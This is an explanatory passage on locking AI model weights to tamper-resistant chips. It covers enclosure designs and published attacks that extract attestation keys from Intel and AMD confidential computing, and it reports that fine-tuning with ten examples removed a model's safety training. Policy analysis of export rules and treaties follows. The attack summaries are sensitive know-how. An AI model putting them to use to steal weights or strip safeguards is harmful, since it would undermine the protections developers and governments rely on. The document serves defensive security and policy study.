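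The tools for physically tampering with chips are getting cheaper. Scanning electron microscopes can image a chip's circuits, and focused ion beams can alter them after manufacture. Chipmakers use the same kinds of tools to find faults in their own products, so it would be hard to keep them off the market. Smaller circuits and more wiring layers help the defender somewhat, because they make it harder for an attacker to find the right spot.

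### Enclosures that show tampering or react to it

A **tamper-evident** enclosure shows an inspector that someone has opened it. The simplest versions are seals and cameras, which inspectors already use to monitor nuclear material. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing methods to AI accelerators would take 2 to 10 person-years. They note that attackers can apparently beat some Cold War seals, but doing this to a large share of a data center's chips without anyone noticing would be difficult. Tamper evidence is therefore useful against an owner who needs to tamper with thousands of chips, but much less useful against weight theft, because the thief may have copied the weights long before the next inspection.

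A **tamper-responsive** enclosure erases its keys when it detects an attack in progress. A thin conductor winds back and forth through its walls, and a circuit constantly measures the conductor's resistance or capacitance. Drilling through the wall changes the measurement and triggers the erasure. Other sensors detect lasers, radiation, sudden temperature changes and disturbances in the supply voltage. Researchers have also tried sending radio waves around the inside of an enclosure, since a probe changes how the waves reflect.

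The sensors need a battery, or an attacker could disable them by unplugging the machine. O'Gara and colleagues suggest keeping the power on even during shipping. The enclosure would have to erase its keys before the battery runs out, or an attacker could wait for the sensors to lose power. A chip that spent too long in a warehouse would then need new keys.

Erasing the keys makes stored checkpoints unreadable, but an accelerator running a model also holds plaintext weights in its memory. Overwriting the 80 GB in an H100 at 3 TB per second takes about 27 milliseconds, and the memory needs power throughout. If the chip encrypted this memory, the enclosure would only have to erase one more key. Leaving the memory unencrypted inside the boundary saves a lot of encryption work but slows the response to a break-in.

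Another approach derives the key from the enclosure itself, using what engineers call a physically unclonable function. No two conductive meshes come out of the factory exactly alike, so a circuit can measure the small differences and compute a key from them. The chip stores its other secrets encrypted under this key. Damage to the mesh changes the measurements, and the chip can no longer reproduce the key. This works without a battery, but Petrie and Aarne describe several limits:

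- Deriving the key can take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks. The enclosure therefore needs active sensors as well while the chip is running.
- The key has to pass through wires and registers when the chip uses it, and an attacker might read it there. Designers can try to place these parts where nobody can reach them without destroying the mesh.
- Losing the key disables the chip only if the chip needs something encrypted under it, such as its firmware. One leaked copy of the firmware could bring every tampered chip back to life.

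The leaked firmware matters more for rules about how people use chips than for theft of model weights, because a chip that has lost its private key cannot decrypt the model, even if someone gets it running again.

To enforce rules about a chip's future use, the enclosure has to destroy the chip's ability to compute when someone opens it. The chip could include thousands or millions of **antifuses**, tiny connections that start open and close permanently when a high voltage passes through them. It works only with the right pattern of open and closed antifuses, so closing many of them disables it permanently. Antifuses have to be part of the original chip design. Petrie and Aarne also discuss charged capacitors, which manufacturers could add to existing designs, and an experimental layer of reactive powder that burns the chip. To protect weights, erasing the data and keys is enough, provided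 that someone also keeps the opened chip from returning to service. Each accelerator could regularly send a signal that nothing is wrong, and the operator would investigate any that stopped sending it.

### Heat, repairs and false alarms

Makers of secure enclosures have mostly worked with small devices that produce little heat. Nvidia's B200 produces up to 1,200 watts of heat, all of which has to get out through or around the enclosure.

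One option is to put the mesh between the chip and its cooling plate. The temperature difference across such a layer is:

difference = heat × thickness / (conductivity × area)

If the chip's face measures 16 square centimetres and the mesh sits in a tenth of a millimetre of ordinary plastic, with a thermal conductivity of 0.3 watts per metre per degree, the temperature difference across the plastic would be 250°C, which would destroy the chip. A ceramic that conducts heat 500 times better would reduce the difference to half a degree, but the mesh would have to work inside that material.

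The alternative is to enclose the cooling plate as well and let the heat out further away. An air-cooled enclosure needs openings, which designers could fill with metal foam so that no straight path leads inside. With liquid cooling, a closed loop could carry heat to an exchanger at the enclosure's wall, so no pipe has to pass through the wall.

Repairs are awkward because a technician who opens the enclosure looks like an attacker. How often this happens depends on how many chips share one enclosure. Suppose 5% of accelerators fail each year, independently of one another:

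| Accelerators in one enclosure | Chance that at least one fails within a year | Average failures in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.15 |
| 8 | 34% | 1.2 |
| 72 | 98% | 11 |

A sealed rack of 72 accelerators would therefore need more than a dozen spares to last three years with some margin. Spares work well in Nvidia's racks, where every chip connects through central switches, but less well with Google's TPUs, which are connected in a grid where a failed chip disrupts its neighbours' traffic.

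Petrie and Aarne still expect large enclosures to be quicker to design, since they don't have to fit closely around one particular chip. But a thief who gets through one wall reaches everything inside. A single H100 holds at most a twenty-fifth of the 2 TB model, while a Rubin rack can hold the whole model several times over.

False alarms also add up in a large cluster. If each of 16,000 chips has one false alarm per century, the cluster has 160 a year, or about three a week. In a training run as long as Meta's 54 days, that would add 24 interruptions to the 466 Meta had. The laboratory can tolerate this if an alarm only erases keys, but if each alarm destroys a chip, it will lose 1% of its accelerators a year to false alarms and will want less sensitive sensors.

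A related false alarm has already happened on Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, which can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel by programming fuses. According to an Nvidia advisory, older drivers did not recognise hardware repaired this way, so attestation could fail on GPUs that nobody had attacked.

### What the highest certificate covers

FIPS 140-3 is the US government standard for devices that store keys and encrypt data. At level 4, the highest, the enclosure must detect attempts to penetrate it from any direction and immediately erase unprotected keys. The device must also withstand or react to abnormal voltages and temperatures. To be certified, a device must be tested against these requirements by an accredited laboratory, but passing does not show that a well-funded attacker would fail.

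In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with the top rating, sold by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although someone had broken an older IBM model. All four are built for cryptography, not for training models, so their certificates are weak evidence that the same protection would work for a B200. O'Gara and colleagues suggest extending the standard to cover high-performance chips and leaks through side channels, such as a chip's timing or power use.

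Petrie and Aarne conclude that the best enclosures look very hard to defeat in the public literature, but that states can probably defeat them anyway. They could not estimate the cost per device. This is a serious concession because they designed the most detailed proposal, and SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels, is meant to protect against state attackers.

### Weaknesses in products on the market

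Commercial confidential computing has no enclosures of this kind, and researchers have repeatedly broken it since 2025. TEE.fail, described in SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*, is probably the most important case for AI. Researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech attached a device costing under $1,000 to a server's memory and extracted attestation keys from current Intel and AMD systems.

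Researchers have also reported Fabricked (Tom's Hardware, *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*), DDRop (SC Media, *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*), and Mior and Skyfall (Khandelwal, *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets*). In the table, TDX is Intel's technology for protected virtual machines, SEV-SNP is AMD's, and SGX is an older Intel technology that protects single programs.

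| Attack | Products | Access needed | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Physical | Attestation keys and other secret keys |
| Fabricked (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the host's software | All protected memory; forged attestation |
| DDRop (2026) | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the host's software and brief physical access | Full control of protected machines on TDX; less on AMD |
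| Mior | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the host's software and startup firmware | Protected memory; forged attestation |
| Skyfall | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the host's software | Data in protected memory |

These attacks target the host's processor and memory, not the GPU. But Nvidia's confidential computing depends on the host processor being trustworthy, so the TEE.fail researchers could also defeat GPU attestation and run AI workloads without protection. Nertney and Mandakolathur say Nvidia aims to prevent devices attached to PCIe or DDR memory from leaking data. They leave protection of the host's memory to the processor makers, who exclude physical attacks. As a result, neither Nvidia nor the processor makers promise customers protection against physical attacks on the host's memory.

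An interlock that shares keys only with other interlocks would avoid much of this, because the host would handle only ciphertext. It would not help in a cluster where gradients have to pass through the host's memory in readable form, as they do on current multi-server systems.

Intel and AMD both said in response to TEE.fail that physical attacks are outside what their products defend against. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation. After a similar attack, Battering RAM, Intel urged customers to protect their machines physically, according to SecurityWeek. The companies sometimes address physical attacks anyway. For example, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* announces updates, starting in December 2025, for another flaw that requires physical access.

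*TEE Anchor* (2026) explains why software updates cannot stop the TEE.fail and Battering RAM attacks. The processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory address to the same ciphertext, and changing this requires new circuits. An earlier Intel technology for consumer computers varied the encryption with every write and resisted such attacks. So engineers know how to fix this weakness, but owners of existing servers would have to replace the processors.

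### A genuine signature from a stolen key

A thief who extracts the attestation key from a genuine server can use it on an unprotected computer to sign whatever the laboratory's key broker expects. Until somebody revokes the stolen key, every check passes and the broker releases the key that decrypts the model. Pogorelec notes that OPAQUE's standard for locking weights to approved hardware does not claim to solve this problem.

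The thief may be able to use the compromised machine even if the laboratory chose a different one. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that an attacker can divert a connection from an uncompromised server to a compromised one without the client noticing. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) attributes this to the attestation protocol, which checks what software a server is running but not where the server is. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the diversion.

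Better evidence has to come from a source other than the signature. *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations vouch for machines, on the grounds that a server in a guarded data center is much harder to tamper with. This is sensible for a large cloud company, but it gives no protection when the organisation that would have to vouch for the machine is the one that wants the weights.

### Why one broken chip is enough

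The damage from a stolen key depends partly on how many chips share it. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, says that Nvidia burns a different identity key into each H100 and destroys all other copies during manufacturing. Someone who extracts one of these keys can impersonate one GPU. But a flaw in the design or firmware is present in every chip of that type. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract a root secret behind the attestation keys of EPYC Milan, an older AMD server processor. Attackers could repeat a method like this on other machines with the same flaws without opening them.

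Many rules about AI chips would fail badly only if a flaw could be exploited across a large number of chips. Petrie and Aarne point out that evading a licensing rule might mean modifying thousands or millions of accelerators, while a single compromised device may be enough to steal data.

Suppose a customer holds 100 chips that can each unlock the model, and an attack on the enclosure works once in 20 attempts, with the other chips erasing their keys. Someone who wants to escape a limit on computing power ends up with about five usable chips and 95 ruined ones, which is a terrible bargain. But the chance of getting at least one private key is:

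1 − 0.95^100 = 99.4%

With that key and the encrypted file, the thief can read the whole model, no matter how the laboratory divided the work among the chips. Even if the attack worked only once in 1,000 attempts, the thief would have nearly a 10% chance of success. An enclosure more than strong enough to enforce a limit on computing power can therefore be far too weak to protect weights.

A laboratory that keeps its model on chips in its own guarded buildings is less exposed to physical tampering, because a thief would have to reach one of those chips. Its greater risk is a flaw shared by the chips that an intruder can exploit through software. Once the laboratory ships the model to customers, a physical attack on one chip is enough to steal the weights, and each additional customer gives attackers more chips to try.

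### Layers, inspections and better designs

Defenders can put one protection inside another, such as a hardened chip in a sealed rack in a guarded building. The outer layers make it harder to bring in equipment such as a focused ion beam, which an attacker would probably need to tamper with the chip. If a thief had an independent 10% chance of getting through each of three layers, the chance of getting through all three would be 0.1%. O'Gara and colleagues also suggest letting each protection trigger the others, so that attackers cannot study them one at a time. But if the owner is the attacker, the building no longer counts as a layer, because its guards work for the attacker.

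**Inspections** can deter an owner who fears being caught. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that hardware for AI governance should aim to make tampering detectable, as in the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections, rather than impossible. This seems right for treaties that limit training, where violations have to continue for months to be worth much. It works poorly for protecting weights, because a state willing to be caught needs to steal them only once.

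**Open designs** would let more people look for flaws and hidden backdoors. Gu and colleagues describe Nvidia's system as proprietary, very complex and difficult to inspect. Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to be open source, so that outsiders can compare the published design with scans of randomly chosen chips. They also suggest using three processors from different manufacturers and acting on the majority's result, which would protect against a backdoor in any one of them. Ansari thinks a single enclosed processor is easier to harden, but warns that it is a single point of failure. Some parts of the design probably can't be open, because makers of secure enclosures usually rely partly on keeping their sensors secret.

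**Formal verification** means proving mathematically that a program or circuit behaves as specified for every possible input. It could rule out whole classes of the software flaws that would expose every chip at once, and a small guarantee processor is a good candidate. Petrie and Aarne say that Nvidia appears to have formally verified the security logic on its GPUs' small control processors. But the proof holds only while the circuits work normally, and an attacker can disrupt them by disturbing the voltage at the right moment.

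O'Gara and colleagues also recommend using varied chip designs, so that one successful attack affects only some of them, and replacing chips every few years. Variety makes a limit on computing power harder to evade, but it can hurt a laboratory that runs the same model on every design, because a thief can attack the weakest one. If each of three designs independently has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw, the chance that at least one does is about 27%. When a laboratory replaces its chips, it can take the old ones off the approved list, but anyone who kept an old chip and its encrypted model can keep trying to decrypt the model.

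## Whether governments should require it

A developer that wants enforced encryption for its own protection can get it without a law if a manufacturer is willing to build the chips. Governments become involved when someone other than the developer wants the encryption enforced, for example to protect a model in a foreign data center or to stop its developer from releasing it. The three main arrangements differ mostly in who decides which chips may read a model.

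| | Voluntary adoption | Condition of export or purchase | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the chips | The developer | The developer, within limits that a government sets | Several governments together |
| Whom it guards against | Intruders, dishonest employees, cloud staff | Also the data center's owner and the country it is in | Also the developer and its own government |
| Can the developer publish the weights? | Yes | Depends on the rule | Only with the governments' consent |

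### What each arrangement adds

If adoption is voluntary, the developer holds the keys and can change the list of approved chips at any time. The encryption protects the developer against malicious code and its own compromised accounts, which ordinary security handles badly. Petrie and colleagues expect adoption to start out voluntary, because demand for model security has already produced confidential computing.

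A government could require enforced encryption for certain chip exports. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the United States might demand such hardware in data centers in countries it trusts less, and in return allow more chip exports to them. The developer would still choose which chips can read its model, but only among data centers that the government accepts. The requirement would mainly add protection against the host country. If its soldiers seized the data center, they would get only ciphertext and chips with expiring licenses.

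Governments can also create demand for these protections through their own purchases. Petrie and colleagues propose adding tamper protection and attestation to FedRAMP, the security standard for cloud services that US agencies use, and to the requirements for chips used in high-security government work. This would not impose requirements on private buyers.

A treaty would take the final decision away from the developer and from any single government. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the third volume of the FlexHEG proposal, describes how a country with a leading model could let another country's chips decrypt it. The second country could use the model privately and permanently, but could not copy the weights or remove the safeguards. This might reassure countries that are falling behind.

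If the treaty required every government to sign any change to the chips' rules, the most permissive government could block a new restriction. If the chips instead locked every large model by default and each release needed every government's signature, the most cautious government could block any release.

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of two rival states to ask whether such agreements would last. They find that staying in can be the better choice if leaving gives a state at most a 75% chance of winning the race, winning is worth about 1.5 times as much as the present balance of power, and an uncontrolled race carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe. A rough version of the calculation counts both defeat and catastrophe as worth nothing:

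value of leaving = 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01

Staying is worth 1, so a state with these numbers would be almost indifferent, and a higher risk of catastrophe would favour staying. The model assumes that the other side notices a violation and responds before the violator has gained much. A one-off theft of a shared AI model's weights breaks this assumption.

Inspections have the same weakness. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing a random 1 in 1,000 finished devices, so the chance of finding at least one of n tampered devices is 1 − 0.999^n. A thief may need only one tampered device, and the chance of finding it is 0.1%, compared with 63% for finding at least one of 1,000.

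### The case for a requirement

A developer suffers only part of the harm when its model is stolen. If someone uses the stolen model for cyberattacks, the victims bear most of the damage, so the developer has reason to spend less on protection than the public would want. Competition makes this worse, because a developer that accepts slower training for security falls behind one that doesn't. A legal requirement would put the same burden on every company it covers.

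Petrie and colleagues also argue that governments will hesitate to restrict their own AI industries unless they can check that rivals are doing the same, and that the hardware for checking takes years to build. If export rules had already put this hardware into many data centers, governments could extend it in a crisis instead of starting from nothing. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made the related argument in 2024 that mechanisms on the chips could make export controls more precise.

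Al Ramiah and colleagues want a much stronger law, under which developers could do large or risky training runs only on chips with model locking. Auditors would visit training sites to confirm that the chips had it. If a locked model appeared in public without approval, its release would reveal the violation. This is an advantage over rules about training, because breaking those rules leaves no such public trace. But this check would not expose a thief who kept the copy secret.

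Some also argue for acting soon. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governments could lose the option of restraining AI if the hardware spreads too widely for them to track. It recommends that new chips should have to prove their location to function. In his April 2026 feasibility study, Ansari likewise thinks that hardware rules are practical only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and that this period is ending. These arguments concern control over computing power more than theft. Protecting weights is urgent because no later law can recall a model that has already leaked.

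### State control and the Clipper chip

Critics of state-mandated encryption hardware can point to the Clipper chip, which the US government proposed in 1993 for encrypted telephones. Two federal agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, so that investigators with legal authority could combine the halves and listen to calls. Privacy groups and technology companies objected. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. Few people bought the devices, and the government gave up the plan within a few years.

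The Clipper chip existed so that the state could read private data, but enforced encryption can stop readable weights from leaving an AI chip even if no government has a key. The comparison with Clipper fits model locking much better, because an outside body holds the decryption keys and a developer who dislikes its decisions has the same motive to defeat the system as Clipper users had.

Aarne and Petrie take the fear of hidden access seriously, mentioning long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They propose either an open design, in which engineers from rival countries justify every choice to each other, or two processors from rival blocs that both check all the traffic. They would also keep the enforcement hardware out of phones and other personal devices.

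Some people worry more about government control over whether chips run at all than about spying. A government that issues operating licences could switch off the computers of a company or university it disliked. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that such a system, applied globally, would have "significant potential for abuse". The FlexHEG proposal would require several major states to agree on each rule, and would let small clusters run anything, regardless of what the governments decided later.

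Agreement among states protects them from one another but does little for a citizen whose interests none of them represents. Petrie and colleagues answer that if governments come to see AI as no less dangerous than nuclear weapons, they will impose some kind of oversight anyway, and that the paper's version would be less intrusive. That is a reasonable defence of the technology in an emergency, but a weak argument for giving governments the off switch beforehand. A law that required only encryption, and left the keys and licences with developers, would avoid most of this objection.

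### Publishing open weights

Many developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Under a strict version of the rule, developers could release models trained on the new chips only to approved chips, so people with ordinary computers could not use those models.

*The Open-Weight Paradox*, an April 2026 paper by Vinicius Santana Gomes, argues that blocking model downloads would most hurt people in countries without their own AI cloud infrastructure. Gomes cites research showing that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and that 30 of these offer GPUs. Elsewhere, downloading a model that somebody else has trained is one of the few ways to use advanced AI without depending on a foreign provider. He argues that without this option, people would turn to smuggled chips and unsupervised services.

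Gomes still supports FlexHEG and confidential computing because he hopes hardware safeguards would let developers keep distributing their weights widely. This works only if users have such hardware, and many of the countries he is concerned about have few advanced chips of any kind. He acknowledges that older hardware is a problem for the transition. Models that are already public will also keep running on machines without safeguards.

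Encryption alone would not preserve a model's safeguards. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers without access to a model's weights undid its safety training through OpenAI's service for customising models, using ten examples and for less than $0.20. If an approved chip lets its owner train an encrypted model further, the owner may be able to remove its safeguards the same way. A controlled release therefore also needs a rule limiting changes to the model.

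Lawmakers could reduce the conflict with open release by covering only models above a compute threshold, or by exempting deliberate publication. A publication exemption would let developers decide whether to publish their weights while still protecting them from theft. If the law had no such exemption, it would effectively ban open release of the most capable models, and governments should argue for that ban openly instead of presenting it as a security measure.

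### Chip makers, cost and simpler alternatives

A requirement could strengthen the companies that already dominate the market. Nvidia sells encryption for nearly all the links in its newest racks, so a law based on existing products would benefit it. Aarne and Petrie warn that manufacturers often tie security functions closely to their own processors, which makes it hard for a government to require competitors to copy them. *The Closing Window* favours renting chips through large cloud companies over selling them to small buyers, which would concentrate control further.

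The usual reply to the concern that a requirement would favour one chip maker is an open standard. Petrie and colleagues recommend building on open security designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, which any chip maker could include. A government would then have to choose between a slower law that is open to competitors and a faster one that favours Nvidia.

Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would accept a 5% increase in costs to satisfy a regulation, or 20% with high-level support. Asad and Grunseid measured slowdowns below 5% for running a large model with well-tuned software, but above 10% for training. Requiring encryption for exported models that customers run but do not train therefore looks acceptable now, but requiring it for training would need better hardware or unusually strong political support. Using processors from two rival blocs would add further overhead, and Aarne and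 Petrie give the example of a rise from 5% to 10%.

Lennart Heim, who studies the governance of computing power, has argued that software or firmware may serve as well as new hardware. Petrie and Aarne agree that these are the fastest options. They describe firmware that stops a chip unless the manufacturer or a regulator renews its licence. Auditors could make the licence conditional on evidence that the operator had followed the rules. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate that such licensing could be ready within a year, and point out that Intel already sells processors with features it can activate later through firmware.

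Heim's argument is strong for voluntary adoption. A developer that guards its own building mostly needs protection from remote intruders, and signed firmware with compulsory encryption might provide much of that protection. The argument is weaker when the chip's owner is the likely thief. Al Ramiah and colleagues rate firmware licensing low on tamper resistance, and Ansari finds that reusing existing chip functions suits domestic rules with cooperative companies but is the weakest option against hostile ones. Special hardware is therefore hardest to avoid for exports to untrusted owners and treaties between rivals, where the public evidence on tampering is also least encouraging.

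### How long it would take

Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in protection would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones at the frontier. If manufacturers began work in December 2026, that would happen between August 2030 and late 2034. It is now too late to build the hardware into every leading chip by Petrie and Aarne's 2027 target, though replacement network cards or new firmware could arrive sooner than built-in hardware.

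Other estimates are similar. Ansari reports that CNAS expected development to take 18 months to 4 years and wide adoption to take another 4 years, or 5.5 to 8 years in all. Al Ramiah and colleagues estimate that the research behind model locking would take 1 to 5 years. Ansari also concludes that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature.

These totals matter less for preventing theft than for limiting training. A limit on training fails as long as enough old chips remain to train a model without it. A laboratory that wants to protect its weights can move them to new chips as soon as it has enough of them, and use the old chips for other work. Voluntary adoption could therefore begin after the 1 to 4 years that Petrie and Aarne allow for changing chip designs, without waiting several more years for older chips to disappear.

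### The law in December 2026

No current US statute, export rule or procurement standard appears to require AI chips to encrypt the weights they send out, or to reward companies for using chips that do, and the rule that came closest no longer exists.

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency for export controls, issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which controlled exports of the weights of some advanced models as well as chips. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, the control on weights applied to models trained with at least 10^26 operations and did not cover published models. BIS thought that no model met the criteria yet.

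The framework also let approved data center operators import chips more easily if they met a long list of security conditions. BIS required them to keep controlled weights on dedicated devices and to limit how fast data could leave through every interface with access to the weights. If someone could extract the weights through an interface within six months, the operator had to restrict that interface to a narrow, carefully reviewed set of functions. For a 2 TB model, this restriction applied to any interface faster than about 1 megabit per second.

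Operators also needed plans to prevent chips from being seized, and they needed software and hardware to detect and defeat tampering. The general federal security standards in the conditions call for ordinary encryption of stored and transmitted data, but the conditions did not require the chip itself to encrypt weights in a way that the operator could not switch off. BIS said that none of the conditions prevented intentional publication of weights.

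These conditions created an incentive for some of the same protections that enforced encryption needs. BIS later announced that it would not enforce the rule, then removed the incentive by rescinding the rule in a regulation that took effect on November 19, 2026.

The new regulation controls access to computing power, and a company could comply with it while its chips sent out weights in plaintext. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence if they know that chips are going to a data center that provides more than roughly 760 H100s' worth of computing power to companies from China and certain other countries. If the data center will not supply enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a violation. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)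 adds that chips already abroad can come under the rule if their use changes.

An earlier rule, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), changed how the agency reviews applications to sell some chips to China. It limits sales of a product to China and Macau to half the volume sold to customers in the United States. Buyers must also screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use.

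Congress is close to requiring location checks for advanced AI chips. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department introduce these checks, and manufacturers would have to report credible signs of smuggling, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. On December 3, 2026, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to put the bill into the annual defence act, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still has to pass that act, which it has done every year for half a century. As of November, the Trump administration had not endorsed the measure, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

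Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes one way to check a chip's location. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 km away, because light could not make a longer round trip in that time. The check relies on a private key inside the chip, as enforced encryption would, so some of the same engineering could serve both. However, a location check would not stop a chip in the right country from sending its weights anywhere.

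The bill would also require the Commerce Department to study further safeguards against misuse, theft and unauthorised transfer of US chip technology. That study could consider enforced encryption, though the summary of the bill's main provisions does not mention encryption.

The EU AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models, a group it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The Act does not require a mechanism in the chip, but a developer might use enforced encryption as part of its evidence of compliance.

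Governments may be able to require this encryption soonest through their own purchasing. The US defence act that Congress passed in December 2025 calls for a security framework for the Pentagon's AI systems, according to WilmerHale's *What The NDAA Means For AI And Cybersecurity* (2025). By June 2027 the Pentagon must finish a separate framework for assessing the models it develops or buys, including security requirements. Officials who wanted to include tamper-proof encryption would first have to define it, since Petrie and colleagues found no existing standard for tamper protection suited to AI chips.
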